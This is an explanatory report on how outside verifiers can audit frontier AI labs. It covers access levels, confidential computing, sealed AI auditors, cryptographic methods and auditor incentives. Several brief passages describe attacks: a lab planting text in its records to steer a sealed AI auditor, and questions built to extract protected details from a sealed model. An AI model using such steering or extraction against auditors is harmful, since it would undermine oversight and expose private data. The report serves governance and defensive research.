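A verifier can find out whether a model answers dangerous questions by asking them, but it may have to examine the model's internals to learn whether the model is hiding an ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, each including everything in the level before.

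| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions to the model, including versions without safeguards; the model's written reasoning; a description of the safeguards; at least 20 working days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of dangerous abilities | Ways around the safeguards |
| AL2, "grey-box" | The chance to train the model further on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each word of an answer | Abilities that ordinary questions miss, with less random error | The model's size and parts of its architecture, which an expert can work out from the probabilities |
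| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal calculations; a breakdown of its training data; full reports of the lab's own tests; more than 20 working days | Hidden abilities, and mistakes in the lab's own tests | The weights and the training methods |

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues drew up the levels. They think labs could already offer AL2, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3 on a model with secret weights.

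*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British security think tank RUSI, rates the possible leaks in more detail. It draws on discussions with 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates kinds of access against kinds of harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, and a dash means that the harm does not apply. The table gives some of the ratings and the findings that each kind of access supports.

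| Access | What it helps to find out | Theft of the model | A rival rebuilding it | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | Hidden abilities or goals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | What it could do after further training | Medium | – | High | Medium |
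| Training data | What dangerous material it learned from | – | High | Low | High |
| The lab's test data and results | Whether the lab ran its tests and reported them correctly | – | Medium | Medium | High |

Google supported the project, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The last row is still encouraging for a scheme between rivals, because a verifier can often tell from dated test records whether a lab kept its promise, and nobody can use those records directly to steal the model. The greater danger is that someone handles the records carelessly, because they also describe the model's known weaknesses.

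The two papers seem to disagree about how risky it is to let evaluators train a model further. Charnock and colleagues include this in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks, while Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to alter a model the riskiest kind of access. The risk depends largely on which copy the evaluator alters. If the lab provides a separate copy on its own servers and deletes it afterwards, the evaluator cannot sabotage the product, though it may still learn how to remove the safeguards.

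Labs and verifiers can reduce these risks in several ways. The table starts with the method that requires the most trust.

| Method | Whom the parties must trust | Does the verifier see the lab's secrets? | Does the lab see the verifier's questions? | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy agreement and on-site review | The verifier's staff | Yes | Usually | In use |
| Confidential computing | The chip maker, the cloud provider and whoever reviewed the program | No | No | Tried on a commercial model |
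| AI auditor in a sealed machine | The same parties, and the AI's judgment | No | Yes, it agrees to them | Prototypes |
| Secure multi-party computation | Enough of the participants not to pool what they know | No | Not necessarily | Practical for simple sums, too slow for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | No | Usually | Slow even for small models |

### Secrecy agreements and on-site review

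The oldest method lets the verifier see the secrets and tries to stop it from passing them on. It usually works like this:

1. The two sides sign a contract that limits what the verifier may do with the information and requires it to destroy its copies.
2. The lab screens the verifier's staff and gives them temporary accounts, which show only the records they need and expire automatically.
3. The staff read the records in a room at the lab, perhaps with an escort, while the lab's systems log every file they open.
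4. They write their report and take no files away.

Banks, drug makers and other industries already use such precautions. The METR and Redwood investigators who worked at OpenAI in 2026 showed that outsiders can examine sensitive records on a lab's premises. The main burden is staff time on both sides. But people who were not present get no proof of the findings, so rival labs have to trust the verifier's account.

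The verifier's staff also remember what they read. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is a particular worry when the companies are direct competitors. The verifier can assign a separate team to each lab, but then no team knows all the labs well enough to compare them.

Contracts also do little once a secret is out. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a language model. Someone then published the full weights on a file-sharing network, and no lawsuit could have made them secret again.

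### Confidential computing

Confidential computing means running a program in protected hardware that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program ran. Phones use similar hardware to protect fingerprints (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

The chip's maker builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts its working memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read the data. It also calculates a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash with a key derived from the secret numbers. An outsider can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending any data.

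In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of a commercial AI model in which neither side could see the other's secrets. AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes AI audits, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, with unused questions from the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, among other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own questions. Trask and colleagues describe the method:

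1. One side starts the protected machine. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides check the attestation to make sure the machine is running the program they expect.
3. The lab sends in its weights and code, and the evaluator sends in its questions and code, all encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, as long as the machine can guarantee that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
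5. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test, sends the results to whomever they have agreed on, and shuts down.

The evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers. This was a large step from a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, which ran GPT-2, by then an old public model, on part of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Brundage and colleagues had written as recently as January 2026 that the technique needed to become significantly more efficient before it would suit frontier models.

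The pilot still required more trust than the method does in theory. The method assumes that the chip maker and the cloud provider will not collude against the user, but Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also verified the attestation. AVERI also could not inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. An attestation shows that nobody has altered a program, but it would still be valid if the original program contained a hidden instruction to copy the questions. AVERI knew about this problem and accepted it, though a competitor of Google's might not have.

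#### Cost and larger models

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, a figure they take from Nvidia, which makes the AI chip they used. Legal agreements and code review delayed the project more than the hardware did.

Flash Lite ran on a single AI chip, but the largest models need many. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports measurements by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight chips. Ordinary confidential computing slows a model by about 5 to 7 per cent. When Pour Demain also inspected GLM-5.1's internal calculations, the slowdown rose to between 33 and 38 per cent, so a 10-hour test could take almost 14 hours.

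Most of the extra delay comes from the link between the main processor and the AI chips, which has to encrypt everything it carries. Normally the processor can start a long recorded sequence of operations with a single instruction. The inspection tool switches the recording off because it has to copy out data at each layer of the model. The processor then has to send hundreds of separate instructions. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could avoid some of this delay.

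They work for a company that sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in the result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) is more pessimistic and calls it impractical to train or use a large model entirely within protected hardware. The GLM-5.1 measurements are good evidence that testing a finished model this way is practical, but they don't cover training. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* considers the underlying hardware ready for use, but says developers still have to build and test the tools that would show an evaluator a model's internals without revealing its weights.

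Even good hardware may leak secrets through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. Rivals with a lot to gain might also tamper with the machine.

#### A data center that nobody controls alone

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers a harder case, in which countries want to check one another's compliance with an AI treaty. It assumes that governments would use AI for military and intelligence work and would refuse to show it to foreigners. The proposed solution relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can use the string to check that it is the same one.

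1. While a country's data centers run, they produce commitments to the code, weights and other data they use.
2. The country later sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that the treaty's members have built together and guard together.
3. The neutral center checks that the data match the earlier commitments, then runs the other side's secret tests on them.
4. Only the results leave the building.

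The commitments could come from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips. Or the parties could install devices that record commitments to all the traffic in each data center's network. Harack and colleagues thought such devices might take only months to develop and install, while new features built into AI chips would take years. They acknowledged many unanswered questions about the devices' cost and difficulty. They judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but that a few years of serious effort could make it possible.

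Secret tests carry a risk for the lab, which can't see whether they do something other than their stated purpose. A test supposedly about biological weapons might measure how well an unreleased model writes software. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", which check that a secret test does what its owner claims, though they accept that these checks may never be perfect.

### An AI auditor in a sealed machine

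Confidential computing can run a fixed set of test questions, but many findings depend on reading messy records. Suppose labs have promised that their staff will not use a new model until it has passed a biological safety test. To check this, someone has to compare test reports, access logs and internal messages. The labs could give the job to an AI model in protected hardware:

1. The lab and the verifier agree on the question, the AI model that will answer it, its instructions and the permitted form of the answer. Both sign this plan.
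2. They check the machine's attestation against the plan.
3. The lab sends in its records, encrypted.
4. The AI reads them and produces an answer. A simple program blocks everything except "yes" or "no".
5. The machine releases that one word and erases the rest.

The verifier then has proof that a particular model, with particular instructions, gave this answer about the records it received, but not that the model understood them. If the AI wrongly reports a violation, the lab needs a way to appeal, such as submitting another document for the same machine to consider.

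A dishonest lab could also add text to its records that steers the AI toward the answer the lab wants. Both sides will want a model they can inspect, so the lab can practice on its own copy until it finds wording that works. The plan could make this harder by listing several models and letting the machine choose one at random.

Free-text answers are riskier than one-word answers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype in which a sealed model answers questions about private documents. Without special defenses, questions designed to extract protected details succeeded 57 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model check each answer and paraphrase any that revealed too much. This cut word-for-word leaks from those questions to about 1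 per cent.

More roundabout questions still extracted protected details from one of the three models about 5 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). An answer that passed the check took 10 to 12 seconds, compared with 2 or 3 for the model alone. That is fast enough for an audit, but Duddu and He tested models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters and used standard research datasets, not a lab's records.

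#### What yes-or-no answers give away

A machine that can only answer "yes" or "no" can still reveal a secret if someone asks it enough questions. Suppose a rival knows that a lab plans to launch a model on one of the next 64 days. The rival first asks whether the launch falls in the first 32 days, and either answer leaves 32 possible days. Each further question can halve the number again, so six answers are enough to find the exact date.

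If a secret has *N* equally likely values, someone who receives *q* yes-or-no answers has at most a 2^*q* / *N* chance of guessing it. With a limit of two questions, the rival's chance of guessing the launch date is at most 4 in 64, or about 6 per cent.

A limit on the number of questions protects large secrets best. If each of GLM-5.1's 744 billion parameters took up eight bits, the weights would contain about 6 trillion bits. Copying them out at one yes-or-no answer a week would take more than 100 billion years. But a single answer can reveal whether an unreleased model beats a rival's best product, so the plan has to restrict the subject of the questions as well as their number.

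The limit must also apply to all askers combined. If three rivals may ask two questions each, they can pool their answers and find the launch date. Hurel and colleagues see a similar danger in ordinary testing, where an evaluator with long-term access could gradually build up information. But a strict limit hampers an honest verifier, since a suspicious answer usually calls for more questions. The parties could hold a few questions in reserve and agree in advance what would justify using them.

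### A sum that hides its parts

Rival labs can also use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. They do not have to give their figures to any outsider or protected machine.

Suppose three labs want to know their total number of serious incidents. Lab A had 4, lab B had 7 and lab C had 1. Lab A starts from a secret number, which would also have hidden the first entry on the graphite producers' calculator.

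| Step | What the lab does | Number it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A adds its 4 incidents to a secret number, 50 | 54, privately to B |
| 2 | B adds its 7 | 61, privately to C |
| 3 | C adds its 1 | 62, privately to A |
| 4 | A subtracts 50 | 12, announced to all |

B sees 54 but doesn't know how much of it is A's secret number. In practice A would choose that number from a very large range, because if B knew it was at most 50, B could work out that A had at least 4 incidents.

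A and C can work out B's figure if they cooperate. A passed on 54 and C received 61, so B must have added 7. As in a cartel with three members, they could also subtract their own figures, 4 and 1, from the announced total of 12, and no cryptography can prevent that.

With a fourth lab, A and C could no longer work out B's figure from the final total alone, but they could still find it by subtracting the running total B received from the one it passed on. A better method is for each lab to split its figure into random pieces. B could split 7 into 20, −31, 15 and 3, keep one piece and send one to each of the other labs. Each lab then announces the sum of the pieces it holds, and the four sums add up to the true total. If A and C pool what they know, they have only two of B's four pieces, so they can learn the sum of B's and the fourth lab's figures but not either figure.

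Similar methods can be used to answer other questions, such as whether any lab had more than ten incidents. They are fast and need little computing power when only a few numbers are involved. Testing an AI model this way is far harder, because a single answer takes billions of calculations. Duddu and He cite a cryptographic system that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of one) with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours.

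### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A lab could use one to show that it reported a model's answers honestly without handing over the model:

1. The lab publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The verifier sends a question, and the lab runs the model.
3. Along with the answer, the lab sends a proof that the committed weights produced it.
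4. The verifier's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Neither side has to trust a chip maker or a cloud provider. But in this basic version the lab sees the questions, so the verifier can't safely reuse them.

The proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, another small model. Proving one run of the model took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions would take about four and a half days to prove. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the same test on a model 100 times larger would take well over a year on similar equipment. *Proof-of-Guardrail* calls zero-knowledge proofs "prohibitive" compared with protected hardware.

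*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much faster alternative, in which the lab commits to the whole calculation and then reveals only a sample of it. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. But the lab has to reveal some of its weights along with the sample, so the method is not a zero-knowledge proof, and repeated checks could expose more and more of the model.

Other researchers are trying to speed up full proofs. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) builds its proof of a language model layer by layer, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses the harder problem of proving how a lab trained its model. A practical proof of training could let a lab show that it had followed agreed limits without publishing its methods.

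### Who checks the inputs?

Lab B can enter 2 instead of 7 in the masked sum. The total then comes out as 7 instead of 12, every step of the arithmetic is correct, and neither A nor C can tell. Cheil did much the same when it understated its lysine sales. More advanced cryptography wouldn't help, because it protects the inputs and the computation but can't show that the inputs describe the real system.

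| What the method can establish | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|
| A model with these weights gave these answers | That the lab's customers or staff use the same weights |
| An AI auditor found no violation in these records | That the lab handed over all the relevant records and did not forge them |
| The labs' incident counts add up to 12 | That every lab found and counted its incidents, using the same definition |

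Protected hardware partly solves the problem of checking a model without exposing its weights. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that tests a model inside such hardware and lets users confirm that the model answering them is one that passed. A similar check could cover the models a lab's own staff use, but only on machines the lab has declared. To find undeclared machines, Harack and colleagues rely partly on satellite images and intelligence work, which governments can use far more easily than rival companies can.

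Commitments can prevent later changes to records. If a lab publishes a commitment to its incident log every evening, it can't secretly delete an entry the next month, because the altered log would no longer match the commitment. But the lab can still leave an incident out on the day it happens.

An auditor could visit each lab, compare its incident log with other evidence and digitally sign the count. The joint calculation would then accept only signed counts, so B's rivals would know that an auditor had approved its count without learning what it was. But to decide whether the right count is 7 or 2, the auditor has to read B's logs and question its staff, and will see many of the secrets that the cryptography hides from everyone else.

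## What keeps a verifier honest?

AC-Treuhand's clients were all members of the same cartels, so favoring one would have risked losing the others. When an AI lab hires its own auditor, the auditor has only one client to please, and that client prefers a favorable report.

Suppose five producers each pay an intermediary €50,000 a year. If it secretly underreports producer A's sales by 30 tonnes so that A doesn't have to compensate the others, it pleases one client but risks losing the other four, who pay €200,000 in total. If it hides the group's papers from investigators, it pleases all five and gives none of them a reason to leave. Joint payment therefore discourages the intermediary from cheating some clients to help another, but not from deceiving outsiders. AC-Treuhand, for example, reported deviations from the agreed quotas to its clients and helped prepare innocent-looking minutes for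 outsiders.

Having rivals as clients does less to keep a verifier honest when one client matters much more than the rest. Ciba had more than half of the tin stabilizer quota in 1990, and the quota system would have been almost worthless to the others without it, so AC-Treuhand could have lost every client in the group if Ciba had left. Nothing in the Commission's decision suggests that AC-Treuhand falsified figures for Ciba, but it had more reason to keep Ciba happy than an equal split of the fees would imply. Clients who share the fees can also agree to weaken the checks, as the stabilizer producers did when they dropped the audits in 1996.

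AI labs that hired a verifier together would be in a similar position. The verifier would have little to gain by passing OpenAI and failing Anthropic on the same evidence. But all the labs would like governments and customers to believe their models are safe, and would save money if the standard were easy to meet. Joint payment gives the verifier no reason to resist them on either point.

### The Gujarat experiment

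The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Private firms audited the plants in the experiment. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator, but under the usual rules the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

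In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. Taking the readings cost more than that, so some auditors presumably made them up. The system already had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

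The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them followed new rules:

1. The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
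4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the repeat readings showed its reports to be.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. The new rules cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, to roughly 6 per cent.

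Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants improved most. Duflo and colleagues measured this in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit, so the result does not rely on the auditors' numbers. They think plants cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

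Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on plants under the new rules. The main problem was therefore the old system's incentives, and replacing dishonest auditors might have achieved little.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. The earlier rule, that lying is unprofitable when *pF* > *S*, applies here to the auditor. The repeat readings raised *p*, the chance of discovery, and the payments raised *F*, the loss if discovered.

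### Could AI labs copy it?

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, and a second visitor could remeasure the pollutants. But there are only a handful of leading AI labs, few people are qualified to audit them, and many of the findings are matters of judgment.

| Feature | How easily labs could copy it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a central pool | Easily | Someone must collect the money and stop labs from withdrawing it |
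| Random assignment | Partly | Few auditors, some with ties to a lab |
| Unannounced repeat checks | Partly | The second team needs the same access, and the model may have changed |
| Pay for accuracy | Only for countable facts | Judgments have no true reading to compare them with |

The pool is the simplest part. The six companies that signed the White House accord could each fund one AAL-2 audit a year for a total of about $6 million, at $1 million per audit, the minimum in Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate. But if companies could stop paying whenever they disliked a report, the pool would have the same weakness as AC-Treuhand's fees. A compulsory levy would avoid this.

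Random assignment would help even with very few auditors. Suppose one of three is lenient. If four labs choose for themselves, all four may hire the lenient one, but if each lab draws an auditor at random, the chance of that is 1 in 81. The draw becomes less useful if one auditor has a financial tie to the lab and another lacks the right expertise, because only one candidate is left. A lab would also have to explain its systems to a new team after each draw, which could take up much of the audit.

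Repeat checks would need a different design. If each of four labs had a 20 per cent chance of a second audit each year, about four years in ten would pass without one (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Repeating part of every audit would be better. If an auditor slanted three of 50 findings, a second team that re-examined ten at random would have about a 50 per cent chance of catching at least one of the three. The lab would have to keep the tested version of the model and the relevant records until the second team had finished, because an honest finding about that version may be wrong about a later one.

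Accuracy payments are the hardest to copy. They could work for a claim such as "the lab ran this test on 3 March", but for a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable, they could only reward auditors for agreeing with the second team. An auditor would then do best by guessing what most experts would say, and would lose money by giving an unusual but correct warning.

### What AI verifiers depend on

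Verifiers disagree about whether to charge the labs they evaluate. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, and Elizabeth Barnes of METR says it has not taken payment from these labs for evaluations. Apollo Research holds in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks its clients for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result and does not accept grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. OpenAI can offer its testers free use of its models as part of their payment.

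Apollo's rules prevent a lab from buying a particular answer, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract. METR avoids that problem but has to raise donations. Its donors presumably worry about AI, and a verifier that never found anything alarming might have a harder time keeping their support. METR also relies on the labs for what it calls "significant" free model access, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Labs can't easily use that access to get a favorable report, but they can take it away. METR promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

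A verifier's staff can have conflicts of interest too. Barnes explains that METR competes with the labs for talent, so its employees could often move to the companies they assess. A researcher who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to embarrass it. One who used to work there may still own shares that would lose value after a bad report. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction.

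Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes audits but doesn't sell them, so it has no audit fees to protect. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, its staff and their colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on ways to make auditors depend less on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors also include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, another evaluator, and all three organizations could gain work if audits became routine. That interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and several would restrict the contributors' own organizations.

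The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 raise these issues more strongly. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, to assess its systems from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but a verifier that might later sell itself to the lab it inspects has much more money at stake than an annual fee.

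#### Who controls the report

A lab can also influence a verifier through its right to review what the verifier publishes. OpenAI's standard terms require testers to get its approval before publishing, but some recent assessments have given labs less control. In its pilot with four labs in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each lab. The labs could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

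Apollo's terms for the embedded assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes, are more detailed:

- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.
- Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
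- If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a safety monitor for a week. If Apollo finds a gap in the logs, it can report that. If Apollo can't find one and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limited the assessment. This is better than silence, because a verifier that can't describe what its evidence is missing may seem more certain than it is.

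Access to employees is limited too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work.

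Employees may be cautious even when OpenAI permits a conversation. Weeks earlier, the company had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, but its staff can't always tell in advance which disclosures it will treat as leaks.

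By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of the assessment. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

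Apollo's complaint is good evidence that it is willing to offend the lab. It also shows how weak a verifier's position is when the lab decides what the verifier may examine. An auditor in Gujarat who was refused entry to a plant could report it to a regulator, whereas Apollo could only appeal to the public.

### Why verifiers cooperate anyway

Verifiers have good reason to stay on friendly terms with a lab because they need its cooperation to see more than its released products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, partly because many risks depend as much on the lab's procedures as on the model. For example, a risk may depend on whether the lab monitors every system and how it responds to a warning.

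The embedded assessments give outsiders some of this deeper access. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo examine selected unreleased models, training data and records of behavior that its monitors had flagged. METR is to study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, and to set its own priorities within the agreed limits. No law required OpenAI to arrange these assessments, so a verifier that refused every condition might protect its reputation but learn much less.

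Cooperation is worth some compromise, but the compromise is safer when readers know what the verifier gave up. A redaction does less harm if the verifier is allowed to describe it. A short delay so that a lab can fix a security flaw is also reasonable, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix findings before publication. But if the delay has no fixed end, the lab can use it to suppress the finding.

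Rival labs would need more reassurance than the public does. A lab that has postponed a product because its competitors promised to do the same has little use for a report in which the verifier admits to having seen very little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

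### Six remedies

| Remedy | What it guards against | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Joint funding by labs | Favoring one lab over another | The labs' common interest in reassuring reports and easy standards |
| Assignment by a public body | Labs that choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | Political pressure on the public body |
| Accreditation | Incompetent auditors | Competent auditors who want to please the client |
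| Oversight of auditors | Careless or slanted work | The overseer also needs experts and access |
| Liability | False or negligent reports | Auditors may refuse the work or write only vague conclusions |
| Rotation | The wish to keep a client for many years | Each new auditor has to learn the lab's systems |

Accreditation and rotation look weakest on their own. Gujarat had both, and 29 per cent of audits still contained a false pass. This isn't a fair test of either, because the regulator distrusted the reports and gave most of them only a cursory review. Auditors therefore had little reason to fear losing their certificates. Accreditation would still be useful in AI, where an honest but incompetent auditor can miss a danger. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certification, with endorsements for particular skills.

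Rotation is harder to arrange with few auditors. If only three can do the work and none may stay with a lab for more than three years, each lab regularly loses the people who know its systems best. An auditor in its last permitted year has no renewal to protect, but it may hope to return later. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, testified in favor of mandatory rotation in the debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

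That law did create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can investigate auditors, fine them and decide who may audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. This body would do the most good if it repeated some of the auditors' work, as the independent agency did in Gujarat, because it could not notice missing evidence by reading only finished reports.

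Liability would give auditors a financial reason to report accurately. A cartel could hardly have sued AC-Treuhand over a false figure, since its contracts with the firm were illegal, but a lab that relied on a negligent report about a rival might be able to sue. The damages could far exceed the auditor's fee. Suppose a lab delays a product because an auditor wrongly reports that a competitor has also stopped, and loses $200 million. If the auditor earned $1 million and had to repay the whole loss, even a 0.5 per cent chance of such a mistake would make its expected loss equal to its fee. Without insurance or a cap on damages, it would write conclusions too cautious to be useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow established good practice, while making sure that someone remains liable for harm.

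The most promising combination, and the one closest to Gujarat's, would have the labs pay into a compulsory pool, a public body assign the auditor, and a second team repeat part of the work. The labs would have no direct say over the auditor's income, and the auditor would know that someone might check its findings. But the government may be a customer of the labs, or want its country's companies to stay ahead, so the public body would need protection from ministers as well as from the labs. The public body would also need a legal right of access to the labs' records, because an auditor's independence is of little use if a lab can refuse to open them.

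### Nvidia and PwC

American financial auditors are accredited, overseen and exposed to lawsuits, but their assurances can still fail. On 4 December 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia told the SEC that it would file its quarterly report late because it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. A material weakness means that a company's controls might not catch a significant error in its accounts. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that, according to Nvidia, an audit of its controls by the accounting firm PwC no longer holds because of these weaknesses.

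The filing blamed senior managers, who had failed to report relationships and to set "an appropriate tone at the top". An honest auditor can miss what managers don't disclose, so the case is not evidence that PwC slanted its report to please a client. It is relevant to AI labs because the White House accord, which Nvidia also signed, asks outside auditors to judge whether a company's controls work. An auditor at an AI lab might check that every required test has a signature and never learn that managers had pressed staff to sign.

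Random assignment and payment from a pool would do little about that kind of failure. At Nvidia, the independent directors opened an investigation on 8 November and hired outside lawyers to run it. An auditor of an AI lab would need a similar power to pursue a suspicion beyond the records management chose to provide.

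## Would a verifier's report change what rival labs do?

A lab that would prefer to hold back, but fears its rival won't, may need only a verifier's assurance that the rival is holding back. Even an honest, well-informed verifier won't change what a lab does if the lab would race whatever the report found, so that lab needs some other reason to stop.

### A game between two labs

Suppose labs A and B each decide once whether to restrain or race, without seeing the other's choice. Restraining could mean postponing a large training run until better safeguards are ready. The table gives A's payoffs in invented units, and B's payoffs are symmetric.

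| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Both labs do best if both restrain, with a payoff of 4 each. A lab that restrains alone gets 0 while its rival gets 3, and each gets 2 if both race. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing, so it should restrain if *p* is above 2/3. If A thinks the chances are even, it races, although B may be just as willing to restrain and just as worried that A will race.

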